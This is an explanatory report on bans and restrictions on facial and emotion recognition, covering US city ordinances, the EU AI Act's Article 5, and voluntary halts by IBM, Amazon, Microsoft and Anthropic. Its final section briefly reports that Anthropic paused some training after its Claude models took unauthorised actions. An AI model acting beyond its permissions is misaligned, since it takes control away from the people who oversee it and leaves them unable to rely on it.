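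The department held its first training session on the ordinance in September 2020, 14 months after the ban began. The delay might excuse the first three searches, but the two in June 2021 came after both the training and the January 2021 bulletin. The department's internal affairs division or the city's police oversight agency investigated each request. The supervisors accepted the police report in April 2023, almost three years after the first search, and recorded better training as the remedy, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Annual Surveillance Report Regarding Surveillance Technology* (2023).

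The list covers only requests that the department knew about and classed as requests. It leaves out a 2020 gun case described by The Markup. San Francisco police had sent a bulletin asking other agencies to identify a man in a photograph, and the fusion centre ran a face search and replied with a name. The police said several officers had already recognised him. The centre's director said it runs a face search whenever it is asked to identify someone, so an officer can get a search without mentioning facial recognition.

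There are other reasons to treat five as a minimum. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported six admitted violations. Secure Justice, the privacy group that sued the city in July 2024, alleges that the practice was more widespread. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, San Francisco's public records appeals body also ruled unanimously that the police had broken state and local law by failing to respond adequately to the EFF's request for documents about face recognition and the fusion centre.

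Even so, the ban probably reduced police use a lot. Police in New York, which has no such ban, received 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so the same rate would have meant roughly a thousand requests a year in San Francisco. Even if San Francisco's police hid dozens of searches, they would have used the technology far less than that. The comparison is crude because the departments differ in many ways, and San Francisco might never have used the technology as heavily as New York even without a ban.

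Violations are much more likely to be documented than compliance. An officer who thinks of requesting a search and decides against it leaves no email for a journalist to find. Reporters also have more reason to write about a city whose police ignore a ban than one whose police follow it. The published cases show that police can evade the bans, sometimes easily, but not what share of officers or cities do so.

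### New Orleans

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in 2020 as part of a wider surveillance ordinance. The city council voted 4 to 2 on 21 July 2022 to lift the ban, when violent crime was at its worst since Hurricane Katrina, according to SDM's *New Orleans approves facial recognition after banning the software in 2020*. Police could again use the software in investigations, with oversight.

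Two weeks later the council voted 6 to 0 for more detailed rules. The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) reported that the sponsors had wanted a judge or magistrate to approve each request. The sponsors dropped this because the criminal court judges objected that they didn't understand the technology well enough. The final rules limited searches to certain violent crimes, sent them to trained examiners at a state facility, and prohibited using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool".

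Politico found in 2023 that police had submitted only 19 requests through the official process in about a year, and that one had led to an arrest.

New Orleans police were also getting facial recognition matches from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, that operates a network of cameras on homes and businesses. About 200 of the cameras had facial recognition. From 2023 the software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and sent the location of any match to officers who had downloaded the group's app. A Washington Post investigation in May 2025, as summarised by the Marshall Project, found that the alerts had played a part in dozens of arrests. Police also used the network after the 2025 New Year's attack that killed 14 people, and when 10 men escaped from the city jail. The ACLU called the arrangement the first known case of an American police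 department relying on live facial recognition at scale.

New Orleans's 2022 rules were written on the assumption that police would run the searches. Instead, a private group owned the cameras, kept the watchlist and ran the software. It had no contract with the city, so the council had no purchase to refuse. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, adds that the group isn't subject to the public records laws that apply to a police department, although it had police permission to put cameras on city property.

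Shortly before the Post published its story, the police said they would suspend the alerts. Two council members, Oliver Thomas and Eugene Green, then proposed an ordinance to widen police use of facial recognition. According to Bolts, it would have made New Orleans the first American city with a formal programme of live facial recognition. The police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, supported it. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reported that she asked how an alert differed from a 911 call from someone who had seen a wanted suspect.

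Project NOLA's system compares everyone on the street with a list, whereas a caller who recognises a wanted man on Bourbon Street does not. Matthew Wollenweber, a privacy researcher who obtained thousands of pages of police records, told Stanley that there was no process for deciding who goes on the list and no audit. For example, he said that when an arrested person appeared to belong to a gang, Project NOLA's staff had looked up associates on social media and added their pictures.

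The council postponed the discussion several times, and Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that Thomas had withdrawn the proposal. The campaign page *Stop Ordinance 35,137* dated the withdrawal to 21 August 2025 and warned that the police might revise the proposal and try again. The withdrawal left the 2022 rules in place.

It isn't clear that the police obeyed them. Emails that Wollenweber obtained show that officers were still sending Lagarde photographs in November 2025 so that he could find suspects with the face recognition system. In one, Lagarde told a detective that he expected to be able to "switch" the service back on for the department soon, and then that he had reactivated her account. The department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints about officers who had sent photographs, saying that asking Project NOLA for a match was not a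 "use" of facial recognition. If that reading is right, the rules don't restrict any search that an officer can get someone else to run. Boston and Portland avoided this argument by forbidding requests as well as use.

Stanley works for the ACLU, which opposes the programme, but the emails are the police department's own. They are weaker evidence about 2026 because Wollenweber had received no records from after November. Stanley presumes that the practice continued, since nobody appears to have ordered officers to stop.

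In September 2026, Ludwig (2026) reported in *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* that New Orleans had become the latest city to refuse to join a $300 million federal grant programme for high-tech policing. At the end of 2026, the city's law permits face searches for certain violent crimes and forbids general face surveillance, but a private network capable of that surveillance is still there. Police officers were among its users a year earlier and may still be.

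### The end of the first wave

City bans spread quickly from 2019 to 2021, but the total has barely changed since. Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley, Alameda, Brookline and Northampton followed San Francisco in 2019. About a dozen more places acted in 2020, many of them after George Floyd's murder, and a handful in 2021, including Minneapolis and King County, which contains Seattle. The Markup reviewed 17 bans at the start of 2021. By 2024 the Security Industry Association counted 21 cities and counties, plus the state of Vermont, according to Biometric Update, and in 2026 the ACLU still put the number at "more than 20". These groups count differently, so small differences between their totals mean little.

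Virginia reversed its ban even faster than New Orleans did. Starting in July 2021, the state barred local police from buying or using facial recognition without specific permission from the legislature. A year later, a new law allowed them to use it for a list of purposes. The software had to score at least 98% in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups, and police could not use it for live tracking or make an arrest based on a match alone.

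California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras began in 2020 and ended on 1 January 2023, after a bill to extend it failed. The restriction could end without anyone voting for facial recognition, which is the risk of setting an end date without an exit condition. Baltimore's 2021 ban, which covered businesses and most city agencies but not the police, also expired, at the end of 2022.

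Rising crime is the usual explanation for this change of mood, and it fits New Orleans well. The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 may also have contributed. Police and amateur investigators used facial recognition to identify rioters, and Governor Charlie Baker of Massachusetts cited the riot as a reason to keep the technology available. It is hard to say how much either mattered. The councils most likely to pass a ban may also have already done so by 2021.

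Most of the city bans have survived. San Francisco's is still in its code, and Portland still lists both of its ordinances among its policies. Where legislators undid a ban, they usually replaced it with rules on police searches.

### San Francisco since 2024

San Francisco has kept the ban but weakened the surveillance oversight rules around it. Proposition E, a March 2024 measure, lets the police try a new surveillance tool for a year before seeking approval. They can then keep using it unless the supervisors vote to disapprove it. Previously, the police needed the supervisors to vote in favour of a tool before they could use it.

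The measure left the face recognition clause in place, but it exempts police cameras and drones from the whole chapter of the code that contains the clause, provided that other chapters confirm the exemption. The police could argue that the ban no longer covers a camera on a lamp post, though opponents could reply that the clause applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter.

In September 2025 Supervisor Matt Dorsey introduced a bill that would make it financially harder to sue city departments under the ordinance. EFF quotes him as saying that the right to sue encourages "baseless but costly lawsuits" and has wasted hundreds of thousands of dollars. EFF replied that the city spent about $70 million settling police misconduct claims between 2010 and 2023, and that people who break surveillance rules should face consequences too.

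Dorsey is right that a city pays for weak claims as well as good ones. But since December 2019 the city has been able to block a lawsuit by correcting the violation within the 30-day notice period. The police department's investigations of its outside searches led to a promise of more training. Without private lawsuits, enforcement would depend mainly on the supervisors, who have shown little interest in it lately.

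The bill was still pending when Bultman's *Provision in megabill could lead to more surveillance in SF* described another proposal to loosen the same ordinance. Tim Redmond, who edits the local news site 48 Hills, guessed that seven of the eleven supervisors would vote for Dorsey's bill. The site's *A move to undermine SF’s law that controls police surveillance* (2025) called the ordinance a success because the public gets a yearly report on new surveillance tools, but the following year its *What happened to SF’s privacy culture?* described the ban as "undercut into ineffectuality".

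That overstates the available evidence. The police have many more cameras and drones than in 2019, but there are still few documented face searches. Secure Justice's lawsuit, still ongoing in 2026, could change that if it forces the department to release more records.

### Federal agencies and private companies

City bans cannot bind federal agencies. When Boston passed its ban, Alabama Public Radio noted that the FBI and other federal agencies could still use facial recognition there. Portland exempted all other government agencies from its rule for businesses, and San Francisco exempted the federally regulated parts of its airport and port.

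This gap has widened since the cities passed their bans. Since 2025 immigration officers have carried a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that can identify a person from a photograph taken in the street. A federal officer could therefore scan a Portland resident's face despite the city's two bans on facial recognition. Portland's council anticipated the general problem and told staff to work with neighbouring public bodies so that residents would not develop "a false sense of security".

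Most city bans also don't cover businesses. Mehrotra noted in 2019 that San Francisco's companies and residents could keep using the technology and share what they found with the police. Portland extended its ban to businesses despite some opposition. Amazon spent $12,000 lobbying the city, its first time doing so, and the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could give police evidence about robberies. The ban still lets businesses use facial recognition where another law requires it.

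### Effects on crime and arrests

Crime fell sharply in New Orleans, and supporters of Project NOLA credit the project for it. Violent crime also fell in most large American cities during those years, including cities without live facial recognition.

The most relevant research is about police adopting facial recognition. *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024), by the criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, compared 268 cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell more in those whose police adopted the technology. But a 2022 study by some of the same researchers found that police use of facial recognition was associated with wider racial gaps in arrests.

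If the 2024 result is right, a ban could lead to more deaths in a city whose police would otherwise use the technology well. But departments that buy facial recognition probably buy other new tools and change their methods at the same time, and the effects are difficult to separate. The study also can't show what happens when a city removes the software, because its data end just as most bans began. Boston had no facial recognition software to remove when it passed its ban.

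A direct study of bans would be hard to do well. There are only about 20, and most began during the pandemic, when crime patterns changed everywhere. Police in some of the cities also kept access to searches through other agencies. Researchers would learn more by comparing the number of searches before and after a ban, but few departments published those numbers before anyone proposed a ban.

The bans are also not the only reason live facial recognition is rare in the United States. According to Stanley, Tampa's police tried it in 2001 and identified no wanted people. Chicago and Detroit later bought similar systems but never switched them on, because officials saw how unpopular they would be. Public hostility had kept the technology out of use in cities with no ban, and it is probably one reason New Orleans' council did not approve it in 2025.

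### The votes against licence plate readers

By late 2026 campaigners against police surveillance had shifted their focus to cameras that read licence plates. These cameras record each passing car's plate with the time and place, and police can search the records to see where a car has been. Facial recognition bans don't cover these cameras, although a record of someone's car can reveal much the same things as a record of their face.

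San Diego's council voted against the city's surveillance cameras on 16 November, according to *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026).

Data sharing is a large part of the objection. 48 Hills reported that agencies outside California had searched San Francisco's licence plate records more than 1.6 million times, and that at least 19 of those searches were connected to immigration enforcement, although state law forbids such sharing. Requests had gone the other way with facial recognition, when San Francisco's officers turned to other agencies for searches they could not run themselves. An audit in May 2026 also found nearly 300 improper searches of the plate records in the past year.

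Procurement control works better for licence plate readers than for facial recognition. The cameras stand on public streets, usually under a contract with a vendor, and a council that ends the contract can have them taken down. Ending the contract also stops the city from adding to the records that outside agencies search. But readers owned by shops, housing associations and neighbouring towns will keep recording the same cars.

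## The European Union's bans on emotion recognition and live facial recognition

The European Union's bans cover 27 countries and, unlike most American city bans, bind private companies as well as public bodies. They are in Article 5 of the AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI according to how risky its uses are. Article 5 lists the uses that lawmakers thought should be banned for everyone. The Act allows a second class of "high-risk" uses but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight.

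Three of the Article 5 bans concern faces and emotions. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces their wording. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain, with dozens of examples, how the EU's executive interprets them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

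| Question | Emotion recognition | Live facial recognition | Face databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the Act prohibit? | Selling, supplying or using AI to infer emotions at work or in education | Using it in publicly accessible places for law enforcement | Selling, supplying or using AI that builds or expands a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping |
| Whom does it bind? | Vendors, employers and schools | Police and anyone acting for them | Vendors and whoever builds the database |
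| What are the exceptions? | Medical and safety reasons | Finding certain victims, missing people and serious criminals, and preventing imminent attacks | None |
| What does the Act still allow? | Use on customers, at borders and by police | Selling the software, searching recorded footage, and private use | Collecting images of particular people |

These bans do not stop anyone from developing the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, along with systems used only for defence or national security.

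### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

The emotion recognition ban applies only to inferences from biometric data. The Commission interprets that term broadly, to include a person's face, voice, posture, typing rhythm, heartbeat and brain activity, but not the content of what they write. An employer therefore can't infer anger from the way someone types an email, but this ban doesn't stop the employer from using software to detect anger in the email's text.

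The Commission also distinguishes between observing an expression and inferring a feeling. A broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile, but may not use software to conclude that they are happy. Pain and fatigue are physical states rather than emotions, so a system that warns a tired driver is legal. The distinction is workable, but a shop that wants cheerful staff could count their smiles and get much of the control that the ban was meant to prevent.

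The workplace ban covers job applicants, contractors, volunteers and people working from home. The education ban covers admissions as well as teaching. Someone learning a language alone may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. Exam software may track a student's eyes to detect cheating, provided it doesn't try to detect anxiety.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception allows certified devices for treatment, or software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. It does not allow an employer to look for burnout or depression, even with good intentions. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft. An employer may monitor stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but may not use the data to judge that person's work.

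Customers get much less protection. A call centre may use software to detect anger in callers' voices but not in its employees'. Shops may use emotion recognition in advertising, and police may use it to screen a football crowd for aggression. The ban does not cover border guards' use of it either. From 2016 to 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, a project that tested whether software could detect lies from travellers' faces. All these uses count as high-risk, and data protection law still applies to them. Since August 2026, businesses that use emotion recognition legally have also had to tell the people exposed to it, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

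### The scientific case against emotion recognition

Lawmakers had two reasons for this ban. The first was that software meant to detect feelings intrudes on the privacy and dignity of workers and students, who are in a weak position to refuse it. The second was that the software may not work. The Act's preamble cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, including its limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability.

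Those terms come from the psychology of facial expressions. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues used them in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of more than 1,000 studies. The Commission's guidelines cite the review through a blog post by the ACLU's Jay Stanley.

Reliability means people who feel an emotion usually make the expected face. Barrett and colleagues found that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but on average less than a third of the time. Specificity means the face appears only with that emotion, but people also scowl when they are concentrating or have indigestion. Generalisability means the first two hold across cultures and situations, but the evidence for that was weak, especially outside large industrial societies.

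A made-up example shows why specificity matters to an employer. Suppose workers are angry 5% of the time, scowl 30% of the time when angry, and scowl 10% of the time otherwise. In 1,000 observations, there would be 15 angry scowls and 95 other scowls. Even if the software identified every scowl correctly, about six in seven of its "angry" labels would be wrong. A better camera wouldn't help, because the error comes from assuming that a scowl means anger.

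Later work has mostly supported the review. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that six basic emotions did not reliably appear with their predicted expressions. The full expression accompanied the emotion only about 13% of the time. Lauren Rhue, an information systems researcher, had found in 2018 that two commercial programs attributed more negative emotions to Black basketball players than to white players, even after she accounted for how much they smiled. Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face analysis service in 2022.

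The best evidence on the other side is a 2021 study by Alan Cowen and colleagues, who used software to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations across the world, such as at weddings or during fireworks. This suggests that faces carry some information about what people feel, which Barrett and colleagues never denied. But an average over millions of videos doesn't show that software can tell whether a particular employee is angry, and the study had no record of what the people in the videos felt. Newer systems that combine face, voice, words and context may do better than those the review discussed, but they would still need testing against people's real feelings, which are hard to measure.

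The scientific objection to emotion recognition also applies in settings the ban doesn't cover. If software can't reliably detect anger in an office, it can't do so at a border either, and a traveller facing a guard has even less power to refuse than an employee. The limits of the ban therefore look more like a political compromise than a conclusion from the evidence. The rights objection, like the Somerville council's objection to face surveillance, would still apply if the technology improved.

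### Live facial recognition by police

The ban on live facial recognition has three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in 16 listed categories of crime, including murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years under national law.

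Police can use an exception only in a country that has passed its own law allowing it. In a country with no such law, all police use of live facial recognition in public places has been illegal since 2 February 2025. A country can allow all, some or none of the exceptions.

Where national law does allow it, the police must take several steps:

1. Assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database.
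2. Get permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority, which sets limits on time, place and the people sought. In an emergency they can start first, but must ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.
3. Have at least two trained people confirm a match before acting on it, unless the law considers this disproportionate. They may not arrest someone on the strength of the match alone.
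4. Notify the national regulator and the data protection authority after each use.

The Commission's examples suggest that these rules are quite strict about watchlists. Police may not put cameras at the entrances to a festival to catch anyone with an outstanding warrant. If they have a photograph of a wanted drug trafficker and reason to think he will attend, they may be able to search for him. It would be illegal for police to scan the crowd from a van outside a football stadium for a mixed list of burglars, fraudsters and people of interest to intelligence services. Police in Britain, which is outside the EU, routinely use vans and watchlists in roughly this way.

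The ban covers private users of live facial recognition only when they act for the police, which under the Commission's test means that the police delegated or requested the work and supervise it. A shopping centre that uses the technology on its own initiative to find shoplifters is outside the ban. A private network like Project NOLA in New Orleans, which chose its own watchlist and sent alerts to officers, might also be outside it.

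European data protection law would probably stop it instead. The Commission lists cases where regulators or courts have already used that law against live facial recognition in a Dutch supermarket, French schools, and French and Spanish football grounds.

Recorded footage is another large gap. The ban covers only "real-time" identification, so searching yesterday's video is legal, though the Act classifies it as high-risk. The Act counts short delays as real-time so that police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The Commission suggests that identification no longer counts as real-time once the person has probably left the place.

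Police may also install cameras capable of facial recognition without permission, because only identifying people with them is restricted.

### Databases of scraped faces

The third ban, on untargeted scraping of facial images, is aimed at companies like Clearview AI, whose database the Austin police searched by going through a neighbouring department. Scraping means collecting material automatically from websites, and it is untargeted if the software takes whatever faces it finds. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the ban applies only if the images come from the internet or security cameras and are collected to create or expand a facial recognition database.

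A tool that looks for images of one suspect, or of a group of trafficking victims, is legal. A company can't get around the ban by collecting images of one group after another until it has everyone's. The ban still applies if the company respects websites' requests not to be scraped, or if people posted the pictures themselves. The Commission thinks the ban does not cover voice recordings, or collections of faces used to train AI models that don't identify anyone.

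Of the three bans, this one comes closest to limiting development, because it forbids building the databases used for facial recognition searches through untargeted scraping. It would be more effective if it had come earlier. The Commission says the ban doesn't cover databases built before February 2025 as long as nobody uses AI to add to them by untargeted scraping, though they must still comply with data protection law.

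Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands had already fined Clearview more than €90 million in total under that law between 2022 and 2024. The company, which is American and has no office in the EU, denies that the regulators have authority over it. It refuses to pay, so a larger maximum fine won't help much.

### How campaigners got part of what they asked for

The Commission's 2021 draft banned police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions, but not emotion recognition or scraped face databases. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) says civil society groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) and Access Now played an important part in defending fundamental rights during the negotiations. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) welcomes the later addition of the workplace ban.

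In 2020 EDRi and its allies began Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to end biometric mass surveillance in public places, whether by police or companies and whether live or recorded. Their official petition attracted about 80,000 signatures, far short of the million needed to oblige the Commission to respond. They had more success with officials and legislators. In June 2021 the EU's data protection authorities jointly recommended banning both facial recognition in public places and most emotion recognition.

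Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, wanted to keep the police exceptions and did not include an emotion recognition ban in their position of December 2022. The European Parliament, by contrast, voted in June 2023 to ban live facial recognition in public by anyone, with no exceptions, and to allow searches of recorded footage only for serious crimes and with a judge's permission. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police, border guards, employers and schools.

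The two sides reached a deal in December 2023 after three days of talks. Parliament kept the bans on scraped databases and on emotion recognition at work and in education. It gave up the ban on emotion recognition by police and border guards, and accepted exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition in return for safeguards such as prior authorisation. Governments thus conceded more on rules for employers and companies than on rules for the state.

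Campaigners were disappointed, and many feared that the exceptions would make live facial recognition respectable. Their fear resembles the abolitionist objection to accuracy audits. But the original draft already had exceptions, so a complete ban was probably never a realistic alternative.

### Enforcement so far

Companies that break an Article 5 ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban on live facial recognition mostly binds the police, and the Act lets each country decide whether and how much its own public authorities can be fined. A police force that breaks the ban may therefore face no fine.

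Sources differ on when enforcement began. The Future of Privacy Forum and the Commission's guidelines give 2 August 2025, when the chapter on penalties took effect. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026. The dates probably differ because the chapter on market surveillance, which gives regulators powers to investigate, took effect a year after the chapter on penalties. During the bans' first months, people affected by a banned system could still ask a national court to stop it.

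National regulators are mainly responsible for enforcement, and countries have divided the work differently. In France, the data protection authority, CNIL, handles all three bans that concern faces or emotions. Ireland's government proposed to have the Workplace Relations Commission enforce the ban on emotion recognition at work and to have a new AI office coordinate several regulators by August 2026. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, gives businesses examples for each ban, such as a call centre that uses webcams to track its employees' anger. But in May 2026 the European Commission reported that countries were still choosing their authorities.

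In early 2026, a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no regulator had announced any action under them. The member states told the Commission that they had too little practical experience to judge whether the bans worked.

This record reveals very little about compliance. Some companies probably withdrew products or switched off features before February 2025, and a regulator would have no reason to announce that. Others may have carried on because nobody was checking. A ban on software used inside a company is harder to police than a ban on something the public can see, since an employee may never find out that a program is scoring their voice.

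General-purpose AI makes enforcement harder. The Commission says the bans apply to general-purpose systems too, but a manager could upload a recording of a meeting to an ordinary AI assistant and ask who seemed unhappy, and there would be no specialised product for an inspector to find.

Regulators can use the older data protection law against emotion recognition when they learn that it is being used. In 2022 Hungary's authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the time, for using AI to analyse emotions in customer calls. For live facial recognition, the AI Act should eventually produce better evidence. Regulators must report authorised police uses to the Commission every year, and the Commission must publish the totals. Those reports will show how often police request and receive permission, but not how often they use the technology without asking.

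### Hungary's face searches

Hungary soon tested the difference between live and recorded searches. In March 2025 its parliament passed a law allowing police to ban Budapest Pride, an annual march for LGBT rights, and to use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Attendees could be fined up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

Attending a banned march is not nearly serious enough to fall under the exceptions to the live facial recognition ban, so whether the ban applied to Hungary's searches depended on whether they were live. Hungarian police send photographs to a state forensic institute, which compares them with official records. The government's defenders could call this a search of recorded images. Civil liberties groups, including EDRi, argued that the institute could return a name quickly enough for police to act during the march.

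The Commission's guidelines give some support to both sides. They warn that taking someone's picture covertly and submitting it for an immediate search may fall under the ban. But they also conclude, in one example, that the AI Act does not prohibit police from searching recorded footage for the organiser of an unannounced protest. A footnote says it is doubtful that such a search would be lawful on other grounds. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to find a peaceful protester.

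More than 100,000 people marched in June 2025 despite the ban, and the police announced afterwards that they would not fine participants, which left the legal question unsettled. The case shows why it matters that the EU prohibition covers only "real-time" identification. The prospect of being identified later and fined by post could deter protesters just as well as being identified on the spot.

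### Postponed duties and a new ban

A 2026 law relaxed some parts of the AI Act and added to Article 5. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Most duties for high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

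The delay did not change the bans, but it weakened the rules around them. Lawmakers allowed emotion recognition at borders and police searches of recorded footage as high-risk uses, but the safeguards meant to make them acceptable will now take effect 16 months late. Until then, people affected by these uses must rely mostly on data protection law and other existing rules.

The new ban covers "nudification" systems, which make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Pressure for it grew in January 2026, when users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, were generating sexualised images of real women and children. Governments approved the final text on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*), and the ban took effect on 2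 December. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices instead of eight.

Many ordinary image generators can produce such pictures, so lawmakers had to define when the ban applies. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the resulting test. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such images, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them. A business that uses the system breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the images.

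For general-purpose products, the ban works more like a safety requirement. A company may build a model that can make these images, and may sell a system based on it if the safeguards are good enough. Under the law, companies should keep those safeguards in line with the state of the art and correct them when users get round them. Regulators will have to decide what is adequate, much as they would under Amodei's proposal to let frontier development continue with sufficient safety measures.

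The speed of the change is encouraging for people who want more bans. When the Commission consulted member states in May 2025, most saw no need to add to Article 5, but little more than a year later they had approved an addition. However, they acted after the technology had produced many identifiable victims, while advocates of a frontier pause are asking governments to act before that happens.

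## Companies that stopped on their own: facial recognition sales in 2020 and frontier training in 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft halted facial recognition sales in June 2020, within three weeks of George Floyd's murder, and Anthropic halted frontier training in November 2026. No law required any of these halts, so each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long.

### The facial recognition halts

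IBM was the first of these companies to stop. On 8 June 2020 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told members of Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software. He opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, and asked for a national discussion of whether the police should use facial recognition.

The words "general purpose" left IBM free to build a system for a particular customer. In 2023 Mark Wilding reported in The Verge that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British Home Office for a biometrics platform that would let police and immigration officers match photographs of faces. IBM replied that the contract was consistent with its 2020 promise and that the platform didn't support mass surveillance. IBM's reading of Krishna's letter is defensible, but most people probably didn't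 understand it that way at the time.

On 10 June Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. Groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using it. Congress passed no such rules, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice. The restrictions in Amazon's terms of service are narrower than its announcement suggested. Police may not use the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, but they may use it to look for missing people, and they can still use Rekognition's other features.

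In January 2024, FedScoop noticed in a Justice Department inventory that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images and video for things such as weapons. Amazon denied relaxing its moratorium, and the inventory did not show that the FBI was comparing faces.

Microsoft followed on 11 June, when its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not do so until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He made no promise about federal agencies or foreign police. Days later the ACLU published emails showing that Microsoft had tried to interest the federal Drug Enforcement Administration in the technology in 2017 and 2018. In 2024 Microsoft widened its restriction by barring US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, for facial recognition.

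Amazon's and Microsoft's halts both appear to have lasted into 2026.

Microsoft went further in one respect in June 2022, when it withdrew features of its face analysis service from nearly all customers. These features inferred a person's emotional state, gender, age and a few other attributes. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using them. Microsoft had much the same doubts about the science of inferring emotion as EU lawmakers later cited for their own ban. It kept the features for Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

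Amazon and Google continued to sell software that labels faces as happy or angry. Amazon's documentation warns that the labels describe how a face looks, not what the person feels. The European Commission makes the same distinction.

### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic made its first halts in September 2026, in response to unauthorised actions by its models. It paused some reinforcement learning and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Fortune (2026) quoted a commentator called Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who wondered whether the pauses at both companies were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*.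 Roon wanted them to act "proactively" next time, before losing control of anything.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph of Amodei's essay that explains the delay. Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January because it had decided that they needed better alignment, and better protection against theft of the weights, than it could then provide. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. The company will extend it if its progress by January is unsatisfactory.

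*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also quotes Amodei as writing in the essay that the company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. These classifiers screen requests and answers for things like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei gave no dates for either measure in that passage. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the release pause had either ended by then or didn't apply to them.

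Some news reports conflated all this. Johnson's article begins by saying that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model, and the headline of Nolan (2026) is *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. But the six-week delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so it can't escape or be stolen in the meantime.

The last measure is an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). That wording would allow the company to use the model for safety research, or even to sell it, during that time.

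Anthropic's current models, and everything built on them, remain on sale during the pretraining delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Fewer people will be doing that research, however, because Anthropic has already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to safety and security work, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

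### Who decides when a halt ends

| Halt | What stopped | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2020 | Sales of general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | No end date | No condition given |
| Amazon, 2020 | Police use of face comparison in criminal investigations | One year, then indefinitely | Amazon's decision |
| Microsoft, 2020 | Sales of facial recognition to US police departments | No end date | A national law grounded in human rights |
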